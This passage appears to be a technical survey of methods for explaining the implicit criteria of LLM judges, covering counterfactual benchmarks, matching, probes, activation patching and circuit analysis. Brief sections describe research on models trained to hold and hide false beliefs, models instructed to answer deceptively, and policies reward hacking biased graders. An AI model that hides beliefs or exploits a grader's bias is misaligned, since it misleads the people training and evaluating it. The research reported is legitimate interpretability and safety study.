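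Zhao and colleagues describe these as opposite patterns, one associated with longer reviews and the other with shorter ones. But according to their theory, the method can't determine a factor's sign. Reversing the second factor's sign changes its correlations to about 0.46, −0.28 and −0.29, which are close to the first factor's, so these features hardly distinguish the two factors.

It is also unclear which text the features describe. The paper discusses the length of reviews, but under the prompt it prints, the judges rate a research paper from its content. If the features come from the reviews, the judges never saw the text whose length correlates with the factor. Zhao and colleagues present the correlations as an aid to interpretation and don't claim they give a unique causal explanation. On another dataset, PKU-Safer, a second version of CARE found a confounder whose strongest correlation,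 again with length, was only about 0.12.

A different experiment gives better evidence that a factor can correspond to a criterion. Zhao and colleagues combined scores from ten small language models, two human annotators and two simple programs, one of which scored answers by length and the other by the presence of certain words. The factor they identified as quality had weights of 0.80 for Mistral-7B and 0.34 for each human, but at most 0.10 for either program. The other factor had a weight of 0.74 for the length program, so it fairly clearly reflected length.

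Gemma-3-1B had a weight of 0.60 on that second factor, while the other language models had weights between −0.24 and 0.06. This suggests that Gemma-3-1B rewards length or something that usually accompanies it. An investigator could find out which by padding some answers and checking whether the model scores them higher.

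## How do explanation methods fare when the true effects are known?

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues had no true graph to compare theirs with, so they tested its predictions. The effect of a single attribute is easier to check if the investigator has a text and its true counterfactual, though the counterfactual is hard to get. The investigator can hide it from an explanation method, have the method estimate how changing the attribute affects the model's output, and measure the error.

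### Restaurant reviews edited by hand

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB* from 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. They asked crowdworkers to edit the reviews by changing one of four attributes (food, service, ambiance or noise) and leaving the rest alone. In a toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers then labeled each text's attributes and rated it from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

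These pairs show how much each attribute matters to a model and to people. Changing the food from bad to good raised human ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and those of BERT, a small language model trained on such reviews, by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42, so the model gave service more weight than people did.

Most of the explanation methods that Abraham and colleagues tested estimated these effects less accurately than a simple baseline called *matching*. To estimate the effect of better service, matching finds another review that has good service and otherwise similar attributes, and compares the model's ratings of the two reviews.

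*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to write the edited review. With a few examples in the prompt, this approach had an average error of 0.30 in estimating the true effects, compared with 0.58 for matching on attributes and 0.52 for the paper's own improved matching method.

### Texts written from equations

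A human edit is still only a guess at what the reviewer would have written if the dinner had been better. In their January 2026 benchmark, LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues avoid this guess by defining the process that produces the texts. The benchmark has three datasets. In one, a model reads an interview with a nurse and predicts violence at work. In another, it diagnoses migraine, sinusitis or influenza from a post on a medical forum. In the third, it rates a job applicant's personal statement, which is close to what an LLM judge does.

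In each dataset, equations with random disturbances set the attributes, and GPT-4o turns the attributes into a text. GPT-4o also receives a *persona*, which contains facts such as the applicant's reason for choosing a career, and a *template*, an outline based on a real text. Both make the texts more varied and realistic. Toker and colleagues treat the persona and template as background noise, like the disturbances, and hold them fixed when changing an attribute.

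Constructing a counterfactual takes three steps, which Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction. Abduction recovers the background noise behind the original text, which is easy here because the researchers recorded it. Action sets one attribute to a new value. Prediction recalculates everything that depends on that attribute. GPT-4o then writes the new text.

This example changes a made-up applicant's education from high school (0) to a master's degree (2). The applicant is aged 33 to 44, which is coded as 1. The equations are LIBERTy's, the disturbances are invented, and each result is rounded to the nearest allowed level.

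| Attribute | Equation | Disturbance | High school | Master's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + disturbance | 0.2 | 0.7 (6–10 years) | 1.3 (6–10 years) |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.25 × age + 0.45 × education + disturbance | 0.2 | 0.45 (low) | 1.35 (medium) |
| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status + disturbance | −0.15 | −0.15 (no) | 0.55 (yes) |
| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) + disturbance | 0 | 0.15 (no) | 0.45 (no) |

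The counterfactual applicant has a master's degree, a medium socioeconomic status and some volunteering. Gender, race and age stay the same because education doesn't affect them. GPT-4o writes the new statement from this list, using the same persona and template. It always picks the most probable next word, so random sampling can't add other differences.

The wording can still change in ways that the equations don't cover. In one of the published pairs, the only listed change is socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new statement also adds mentions of leading teams and increasing client engagement. If a model rates the new statement higher, the benchmark attributes the whole difference to socioeconomic status. The "true" effect is therefore specific to this text generator and partly reflects how GPT-4o writes. Human annotators also found that 15% of the attribute values in the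 job applications were neither stated nor implied in the text, compared with 2% for the nurses and none for the patients.

### Scoring an explanation

Let f(x) be the probabilities that a model gives to each class for text x, and let x̃ be the counterfactual. The *individual causal concept effect* is the difference:

effect = f(x̃) − f(x)

Averaging such differences over many texts gives an average treatment effect. Suppose a model's probabilities for "not recommended", "potential hire" and "recommended" go from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) when the applicant gains a master's degree. The effect is (−0.4, +0.2, +0.2).

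*Error distance* measures how far an estimate is from this. It averages three numbers: the straight-line distance between the two lists, the difference in their overall size, and the cosine distance, which compares only their direction. For an estimate of (−0.2, +0.2, 0), these are 0.28, 0.21 and 0.13, so the error distance is 0.21.

Some explanation methods only produce importance scores on an arbitrary scale, so judging them by error distance would be unfair. Gat and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, *order-faithfulness*, under which a method should rank one change above another exactly when its true effect is larger. Toker and colleagues scored this by checking, for each class, whether the method gets the sign of the difference between two effects right. In this example, the second change is to the applicant's age.

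| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of education | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| True effect of age | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| True difference | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Estimated effect of education | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Estimated effect of age | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Estimated difference | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The signs of the two differences agree for two of the three classes, so the score is 0.67. Guessing the signs at random would give about 0.5.

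Gat and colleagues proved that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, while any method that uses only existing data can get the order wrong when there is a hidden confounder. But the proof requires the model's expected prediction to be the same for the approximate counterfactual as under the real intervention, and a language model's rewrite may not meet that condition.

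### Matching beats rewriting

Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models. Three were small models that they had trained for each task (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5), and two were general models that they only prompted (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o). The matching methods had 500 texts to choose from and averaged the three best matches. They differed in what counted as similar:

- *Fine-tuned matching* compares the texts' internal representations in a DeBERTa model trained to predict the outcome, such as the disease.
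- *Attribute matching* compares predicted attribute values.
- *General matching* compares ordinary sentence embeddings.

Gemini-1.5-Pro produced the generated counterfactuals by rewriting the text. *Linear erasure*, done with a method called LEACE, changes the model's internal activations instead of the text. It removes everything about an attribute that a linear formula could read from the activations, then compares the model's output before and after. The researchers used it only on the diagnosis data, where erasing a symptom has a clear meaning. Each cell gives the error distance (lower is better), then the order-faithfulness (higher is better).

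| Method | All models | DeBERTa | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.34, 0.74 | 0.16, 0.88 | 0.48, 0.70 |
| Attribute matching | 0.44, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.78 | 0.52, 0.68 |
| General matching | 0.49, 0.65 | 0.49, 0.69 | 0.53, 0.67 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.50, 0.59 | 0.58, 0.49 |
| Linear erasure (diagnosis only) | 0.65, 0.46 | 0.62, 0.42 | not tested |

Linear erasure is not clearly worse than rewriting. On the same data and the same three models, generated counterfactuals scored 0.59 and 0.47.

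Fine-tuned matching gets its best results when explaining a DeBERTa model trained on the outcome, and it finds its matches with another DeBERTa model trained on the same outcome. An investigator of LLM judges would mostly lose the advantage of this similarity. For GPT-4o, the method's lead over general matching shrinks to 0.05 on error distance and 0.03 on order-faithfulness.

In the test most like LLM judging, where GPT-4o rates job applicants, the ranking of methods depends on the metric. Generated counterfactuals had the lowest error distance of any method (0.43, against 0.50 for fine-tuned matching) but also the lowest order-faithfulness (0.60, against 0.65). The averages over five models and three tasks are therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for explaining a judge.

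*Concept attribution* did worst at ranking attributes by overall importance. Toker and colleagues implemented it by combining two methods, TCAV and ConceptShap. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the internal activations of texts that have an attribute from those of texts that lack it, and uses the direction that separates them to represent the attribute. ConceptShap then adds each direction to every possible combination of the others and averages how much it improves the model's predictions.

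The researchers compared the resulting rankings with the true average effects and measured the share of attribute pairs in the right order. ConceptShap scored 0.44 on workplace violence, 0.33 on diagnosis and 0.45 on job applications, all worse than guessing. Fine-tuned matching scored 0.86, 0.88 and 0.78, although those averages also include the two prompted models. A direction can improve predictions because it carries information about a correlated attribute, so its contribution may not reflect the effect of the attribute it is meant to represent.

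### Total effects and direct effects

Generated counterfactuals performed best on CEBaB but did worse than other methods on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues argue that language models scored well on CEBaB for imitating human editors, since both make small changes to a short text. LIBERTy's references come from the process that produced the text, which a model rewriting that text has no access to.

Part of the difference comes from what each benchmark measures. An attribute's *direct effect* is its effect when the other attributes stay fixed. Its *total effect* also includes the effects of any attributes that change because of it. Suppose a model gives the applicant with a high school education a 10% chance of "recommended". The chance rises to 25% if only the degree changes, and to 40% if status and volunteering change with it. The direct effect is 15 percentage points and the total effect is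 30. CEBaB measures direct effects, because its editors had to leave the other attributes unchanged. LIBERTy measures total effects, so a rewriter that changed only the degree would miss half of the effect in this example.

The prompts that Toker and colleagues tried on the job applications fit this account, up to a point. Telling Gemini to change one attribute and leave everything else unchanged gave the worst results, with an error distance of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49. The best prompt scored 0.54 and 0.58. The paper labels it "Fix All", but its wording lets Gemini adjust attributes that depend on the one it changes. (The text of the paper names a different prompt as the best, one that lists the mediators and holds the confounders fixed, and the main experiments used that one. It scored 0.57 and 0.54.)

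In the diagnosis data, five of the seven symptoms have no effect on any other symptom, so their total and direct effects are the same. Generated counterfactuals should have done best on this dataset, but they did worst, at 0.67 and 0.36, so something other than the difference between total and direct effects seems to matter more. Llama-3.1's score of 0.10 pulled the second figure down. A score so far below chance suggests that many rewrites left its output unchanged, because a predicted difference of zero matches neither a positive nor a negative one.

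Another likely cause is the rewording. If an odd phrase in the original happened to raise the model's rating, an edited text usually keeps the phrase. LIBERTy's regenerated text may lose it, and three matched texts with other personas will lack it too. Matching would then have a lower error distance for a reason unrelated to the attribute. Rewording can't explain matching's better order-faithfulness, though, because comparing two changes to the same text cancels out the original's rating. Regenerating each text with no attribute changed would show how much of a reference effect is due to rewording, much as Yang and colleagues' paraphrases did for edits. Gemini-1.5-Pro is also an old model, and a current one might follow the instructions better.

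Someone looking for a judge's implicit criteria usually wants direct effects. Race had the third-largest total effect on GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants, after work experience and education. In LIBERTy's equations, race affects education, which affects experience, certificates and volunteering. A judge that ignored every mention of race would therefore still show a total effect of race. Both fine-tuned matching and generated counterfactuals left race out of their top three. This omission is an error by the benchmark's standard, but it doesn't show that the methods missed a bias in GPT-4o.

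The same problem affects another of the paper's conclusions, that proprietary models have become much less sensitive to demographic attributes, probably through training meant to reduce bias. GPT-4o was less sensitive to an applicant's race, gender and age than the equations imply, but in the interviews with nurses it was more sensitive to race than the other four models were. Race affects a nurse's department in those equations, and the department strongly affected GPT-4o's output, so total effects alone can't show whether race also affected the output directly.

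### Consequences for recovered graphs

The four-phase pipeline depends on generated texts, so these results raise doubts about it but don't test it directly. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues study how a model reads a text, so the rewrites don't need to reflect how degrees and volunteering go together in the world. The model also checks each rewrite before the pipeline accepts it, which Gemini did not do in LIBERTy. Still, the graph mostly describes how the model reacts to rewritten texts. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues used LIBERTy's diagnosis texts, the dataset on which generated counterfactuals did worst, so they could have checked whether the effects implied by their graphs match LIBERTy's reference effects.

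LIBERTy scores how well methods estimate effects, not how well they recover graphs. The arrows in its known graph also point from the disease to the symptoms, so even a perfect graph of how a model processes the texts could differ from it.

The list of attributes is easier to compare. Gemini-2-Flash named four of the seven symptoms used to generate the data, and the other two models named five, although Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues report that their pipeline recovered these symptoms. None of the models named dizziness or headache. In the generating graph, all links between symptoms lead to headache, so the recovered lists leave no true link between symptoms to find. The pipeline's filter may have removed headache because it can indicate any of the three diseases.

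Researchers have scored both attributes and links in graphs of the world. In Liu and colleagues' apple benchmark for COAT, every attribute that COAT kept with GPT-4o was a known cause of the rating or another of its close relatives in the graph. *Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models* (2025) used a version with images and also compared the links with the known graph. The paper's method came closest to that graph in most cases, while COAT missed attributes and struggled to determine the direction of some links. A method can therefore be accurate about the attributes it names and still recover a poor graph.

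### Models with planted criteria

Researchers can also plant a criterion in a model and test whether a method finds it. They then know the right answer about the model itself, which they would not learn from knowing only how the texts were generated. Plunkett and colleagues planted the weights of their fictional characters this way, although they were testing self-reports.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender or age in models that make medical choices. An AI agent then investigated each model, and a language model scored its conclusions from 1 to 5 against a description of the planted bias. The agent recovered the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Access to the model's internals helped with race but worsened the results for age. In one case, the agent used a tool that steers the model's activations, theorized that the model always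 chose lithium for bipolar disorder, and never tested the patient's age. Every attempt with that tool scored 1, while attempts without it scored 3 or slightly more. Planted biases can therefore show when an agent fails to test the right factor, as well as when a tool measures poorly.

*Diff Mining* (2026) studied a language model with known false beliefs. Other researchers had trained it to hold 52 such beliefs about reward models, such as that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, and then to hide them. The method looks for words whose predicted scores changed most during training. It found words including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another of the beliefs. However, the beliefs were about other models' criteria, and finding a word doesn't show how a criterion affects a verdict.

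Some tests use synthetic preferences or known biases instead. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) extracted written principles from artificial preference data but, as a proof of concept, tested them on the same data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the preference data in RewardBench2 and found familiar patterns, such as a preference for longer answers, but had no target model to check them against. In the data on following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate features passed. Without a planted pattern to look for, the researchers couldn't tell whether this data contained no such pattern or the method couldn't express it.

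Planted biases in a grader also show which criteria matter in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on rewards with known biases, including one toward certain wording and one toward answers that praise themselves. For these two biases, the biased reward kept rising while a clean reward leveled off or fell. In two other settings, the models never exploited the bias, probably because they rarely produced the behavior it rewarded. A grader biased toward self-praise would be useful for testing the graph methods, since an investigator would know in advance that self-praise should be a parent of the verdict.

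Arrows between attributes are harder to plant than arrows from an attribute to the verdict. An investigator could train a judge to favor complete answers and check whether completeness appears as a parent of the verdict. To plant an arrow from length to completeness, the judge would also have to perceive longer answers as more complete. Training it to report higher completeness for longer answers might change only its reports and not its verdicts.

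## What do probes and circuit analysis show that graphs of judgements do not?

Most of the methods so far use only texts and verdicts. When the judge is an open-weight model, an investigator can also study the computation that turns a text into a verdict, and change it while the judge is running.

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Mistral-Small-24B, for example, has 40 layers, and each list has 5,120 numbers. A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that an investigator trains to predict some property from these numbers. A probe for whether answer B is longer than answer A could take the form

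P(B is longer) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations just before the egg judge's verdict and w is an equally long list of weights. The term w·h multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The investigator fits w and b on several hundred pairs, leaves the judge itself unchanged, and checks the probe on new pairs.

### Readable and used

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the judge may not use it. For instance, the judge might track length to predict where a text will end, and ignore length when choosing an answer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and other limits of the method. A very flexible probe can also compute a property that the model never represented, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations.

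Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features a probe reads differ from those a model uses to answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to give deceptive answers to true-or-false questions, and took an existing probe that reads truth from its activations. They split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features twice, once by how closely they matched the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones.

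The contrast shrank when the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. The figures were then 12%, 8.5% and 1%, so the model made some use of the features that only the probe ranked highly.

A property can also affect the output even when probes can't easily read it. In a vision model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that activations in the middle layers influenced the predicted count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same image regions, but changing those activations had no effect. A judge's output may therefore depend on clarity even if a probe for clarity fails.

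### Changing the activations

To test whether the judge uses a property, an investigator has to change the activations and see whether the verdict changes. Erasure, which LIBERTy tested, removes the property from the activations. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another, as in the earlier example where answer B was cut to one line.

Suppose the judge chooses B with a probability of 0.9 when it sees the full answer (the clean run) and 0.3 when it sees the short version (the corrupted run). Copying one attention head's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the probability to 0.6. The usual measure is the share of the difference that the copy restores:

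effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5

The head therefore carries something that affects the verdict. The result doesn't show what it is, because the full answer is longer, more complete and less clear than the short one. Patching shares this weakness with rewriting, because both methods infer the criterion from the difference between two texts, and the texts usually differ in several ways.

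*Distributed alignment search* looks for a single variable that the model has spread over many activations. The investigator searches for a direction such that replacing only the corrupted run's position along it with the clean run's position produces the clean run's output. Suppose a head produces (3, 1) in the clean run and (1, 2) in the corrupted run, and the search has found the direction (0.8, 0.6). The position along that direction is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 in the clean run and 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2 in the corrupted run. Moving the corrupted activations one unit along the direction gives (1.8, 2.6), which matches the clean run's position and leaves the component perpendicular to the direction unchanged.

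### One evaluation, two answer formats

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used these techniques in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* to study why a model's judgement can depend on the answer format. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

The researchers tested five open-weight models with roughly 8 to 27 billion parameters on grammar, logical consistency, similarity of meaning, helpfulness and the positivity of reviews. For each task, they paired an item deserving a high rating with one deserving a low rating, then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference in ratings. A *circuit* is the small set of connections that accounts for most of such a difference. In 21 of the 25 model-task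 combinations, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference. These circuits are very sparse, given that Gemma-3-12B, for example, has about 1.46 million candidate connections on the grammar task.

Feldhus and colleagues also traced circuits for classification versions of the tasks, such as yes-or-no questions. They call the part shared by the rating and classification circuits the *Latent Evaluator*, and the remaining parts *Task Formatters*. On their account, the Latent Evaluator produces one judgement and the Task Formatters turn it into a number or a label, sometimes badly.

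There is strong evidence for a common signal within the rating format. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between high-rated and low-rated sentences on the grammar task, doubled it, and added it to Qwen2.5-7B's activations while the model rated logical consistency. The average rating rose from 2.75 to 4.94. In Gemma-3-12B, adding random vectors of the same size lowered the rating in all 20 runs, so the vector's direction mattered, not only its size.

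Researchers used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in one head of Gemma-3-12B. When they changed the activations along this direction on a different task, average ratings moved by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. This effect is modest, but much larger than the change of less than 0.01 points from random directions.

The evidence that the same signal is used for both ratings and classifications is weaker. Feldhus and colleagues copied the Latent Evaluator's activations from a prompt that produced a rating of 5 into a classification prompt that would normally produce a negative answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, this made the answer positive in at least 99% of cases on four tasks and 66% on the fifth. On the other four models, it did so in more than half of cases for only 2 of 19 model-task combinations.

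The researchers attribute the failures to the formatters, though they recognize that the Latent Evaluator's activity could itself depend on the format. Their steering results leave that possibility open. A direction taken from the yes-or-no similarity task raised similarity ratings by more than 0.1 points in only one of the five models, and it lowered them by more than 0.6 in two. The direction should have worked better if both formats used the same signal. Copying the other way, from classification to rating, gave partial support. The expected rating rose in most cases, but the rating the model gave rarely changed.

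They also asked whether the direction from distributed alignment search could serve as a judge on its own. They trained it to reproduce the model's own ratings, without the human labels used to train the supervised probe. The table shows rank correlations with the human labels, averaged over the five models.

| Signal | Sentence similarity | Yelp reviews | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rating the model gives | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
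| Average rating, weighted by the model's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Supervised probe | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Single direction | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

The single direction performs nearly as well as the probe, and slightly better on helpfulness, where the probe had only 200 labeled examples. The direction is of little practical use as a judge, because the probability-weighted rating did better in 13 of the 15 combinations and requires no access to activations.

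A direction taken from grammar ratings also raises ratings of logic, which is the most informative result for finding implicit criteria. The direction therefore can't represent grammar, and may represent general approval or simply a high number. The circuit shows where different criteria have merged and can no longer be told apart. It also gives some reason to take halo effects seriously, since a halo effect would need a general signal of approval.

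### Preferences missing from the verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, asked whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict still contains the information needed for the right one. They trained a probe on each of 50 open-weight judges to predict which of two answers people preferred. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers, while the probes' predictions matched them 84.6% of the time.

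Much of that gap could come from length. The shorter answer is the right one 79.9% of the time on this benchmark, and a probe trained on its labels can learn to choose it. The table compares all eight benchmarks in the study.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
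| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe's advantage is large only where length predicts the human label. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the linear influence of length and eight other surface features before training the probe, its accuracy on LLMBar fell to 68.6%, against 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. On a subset balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the judge's verdicts 48.2%. Probes can therefore recover some information beyond the measured surface features, though much less than the headline figure suggests.

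They also predicted that probes would give no advantage when a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric, because there is no second answer to compare for length. Results on two sets of answers in Indian languages matched the prediction. But the judges' scores (−0.006 and 0.013) and the probes' scores (0.017 and −0.053) both had almost no correlation with the human scores there, so the results provide little evidence about when probes help.

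Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that a preference is readable from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the readable preference to reach its verdict. They establish the first two and leave the third open. This distinction matters because a probe that is right when the verdict is wrong has found something the judge did not use. The probe's weights describe what predicts human choices, and they could differ completely from the judge's implicit criteria.

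Their interventions on 41 of the judges are more useful for finding those criteria. Copying activations from a run with the answers swapped first changed the verdict at a median of 58% of the network's depth. Decoding the activations with the model's own output layer first gave the final verdict at 91%. The 58% figure is approximate because the researchers tried ten depths on 8 to 12 pairs per judge. A judge's verdict can evidently be settled well before this kind of decoding reveals it.

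The researchers also traced two biases. Switching off a few attention heads reduced the preference for answers in a particular position by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. For length, they removed a direction they had found in the activations, which changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11 but left agreement with the human labels unchanged.

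The four-phase pipeline's graphs have no variable for answer order, and none of its published attribute lists includes length. An intervention on the judge's internal activations can test whether either affects the verdict. It doesn't show whether length acts directly or by making an answer seem more complete, because removing the length direction would block both routes.

### Do circuits separate readability from accuracy?

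Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, came closer to studying named criteria. They had GPT-4o insert single errors of eight types into news summaries. Four types, such as a wrong tense or a misspelling, affected readability. The other four, such as a swapped name or number, affected what the paper calls adequacy, meaning fidelity to the article. Because each pair of summaries differed by one known error, patching could trace that error through the network. The judges were Themis and Prometheus, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters trained for evaluation.

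In both judges, early layers registered the error where it occurred. Attention heads in the middle layers then passed information about it to the position where the judge writes its rating, and later layers produced the rating. The rating became readable at layer 26 of 32 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus, regardless of the error.

Vasava and Jiang conclude that the judges use different attention strategies for the two criteria, with the effects of readability errors spreading to neighboring words and those of adequacy errors staying concentrated. The type of error explains their detailed results better than the criterion does. The effects of wrong prepositions spread, and those of swapped names and numbers stayed concentrated, but four other types, two from each criterion, had weak effects near the error: tense errors, reordered sentences, wrong pronouns and negations.

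In Themis, readability errors involved extra heads in layers 7 to 9. Both kinds of error then relied on the same band of heads in layers 10 and 11 and led to a single rating. The study therefore found that the criteria were partly separate before layer 10, but it found no separate internal scores for readability and adequacy that the judge later combines.

The researchers kept only pairs where the error changed the rating, which the patching measure requires. As a result, the analysis can't detect a criterion that the judge ignores. The study does show something about the judge's priorities, since Themis settled on a rating of 2 for swapped names and negations, 3 for most other errors and 4 for wrong tenses. But anyone could learn that from the ratings, without examining the model's internals.

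### A causal graph over internal features

A graph with arrows between internal features would look more like the graphs of judgements. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) builds such graphs for GPT-2 Medium, which is tiny by current standards at 355 million parameters. It uses science questions, yes-or-no questions that need several steps, and logic puzzles, but no judging tasks.

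A sparse autoencoder first turned the activations at layer 12 into 256 features, of which 13 were active for any input. The researchers kept the 64 most frequently active ones. They then searched for weights W that predict each feature from the others:

C ≈ CW

Each row of C holds the feature values for one input, and a weight Wᵢⱼ above zero stands for an arrow from feature i to feature j. Penalties kept most weights near zero and discouraged loops. The three resulting graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows.

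To test a graph, the researchers set one feature to zero and measured how much this changed the features it points to. They did this for features with many outgoing arrows and for random features, and took the ratio of the two effects. The average ratio, which they call the Causal Fidelity Score, was 5.65. When they chose the first group at random instead of by outgoing arrows, the score was 1.03, and when they chose the most strongly active features, it was 2.48.

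However, the formula for the score sets the feature to zero in the fitted equations, not in GPT-2. If a feature has a value of 3 and weights of 0.2 and 0.4 on two others, the equations predict changes of 0.6 and 1.2, an average of 0.9, regardless of how GPT-2 would respond to removing that feature from its activations. The score therefore measures how strong the arrows are in the graph but does not show that the same effects exist in GPT-2.

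The comparison is also lopsided because random features often have no outgoing arrows, so their effect is zero. The formula replaces the zero with 0.001 and caps the ratio at 10, and Meherab and colleagues report that many ratios reach the cap. An average of 5.65 could arise if half of the ratios were 10 and the other half only 1.3. They call the score a lower bound because of the cap, but they also suggest comparing only with random features that have outgoing arrows, which could well lower the score.

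The features have numbers instead of names, so a reader learns that feature 18 is a hub but not what it represents. To apply the method to a judge, an investigator would have to describe the features, add the verdict to the graph, and remove features from the judge's activations during an actual run.

### Five methods side by side

The table compares these methods with those from earlier sections.

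| Method | Access needed | Are criteria named? | Dependence among criteria | Causal evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on attribute scores | Verdicts and attribute scores | Yes | Not shown | None | Missing or badly measured attributes distort the weights |
| Rewriting | Verdicts on edited texts | Yes | Only if someone also measures the other attributes | Changes to the text | The edit changes more than one attribute |
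| Graphs of judgements | Verdicts, attribute labels and rewrites | Yes, usually by the model | Shown as inferred arrows | Indirect, from independence tests | Different graphs fit the same data |
| Probes | Activations and labels for training | Yes, by the investigator | Not shown | None without an intervention | The judge may not use what the probe reads |
| Circuits | Activations, and the ability to change them | Rarely | Shown among components, not criteria | Changes to the activations | The meaning of a component is unclear |

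The main argument for named criteria is that the people who need an explanation can use them. A job applicant can dispute a rejection that depended on race or on the length of a personal statement, and an auditor can decide whether a criterion is legitimate. Neither can do much with the finding that head 3 in layer 45 affected the rating. Methods based on verdicts also work on models whose weights are private, and on much larger models. Cao and colleagues profiled judges with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, whereas Feldhus and colleagues had to limit their data in order to trace models with 27 billion.

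Internal interventions have the advantage of acting on the run that produces the verdict, whereas the labels in a graph of judgements come from a separate call. If adding a direction to the activations changes the verdict, that is causal evidence of a kind that is missing for the labels.

An investigator could also combine the two approaches to settle the earlier question of whether clarity makes an answer seem complete or completeness makes it seem clear. Any rewrite changes the wording, but with access to the activations the investigator could leave the text alone:

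1. Train probes for perceived clarity and perceived completeness on the activations that precede the verdict, using labels that don't refer to the verdict.
2. Shift the activations along the clarity direction at a middle layer, and record the completeness probe's reading at a later layer as well as the verdict.
3. Repeat the shift while holding the activations at their original position along the completeness direction.
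4. Do the same with random directions of equal size, since Feldhus and colleagues found that these can also move ratings a long way.

If clarity affects the verdict through completeness, shifting clarity should raise the completeness reading and the share of favorable verdicts, and holding completeness fixed should cancel the effect on the verdict. If completeness affects clarity instead, shifting clarity should change neither the completeness reading nor the verdict. None of the studies above ran this experiment. Clear answers are often complete, so the two probes may learn overlapping directions. A shift along one would then move the other even if the judge never infers completeness from clarity. The investigator would need training pairs in which the two attributes vary independently, which again means writing good counterfactual texts.
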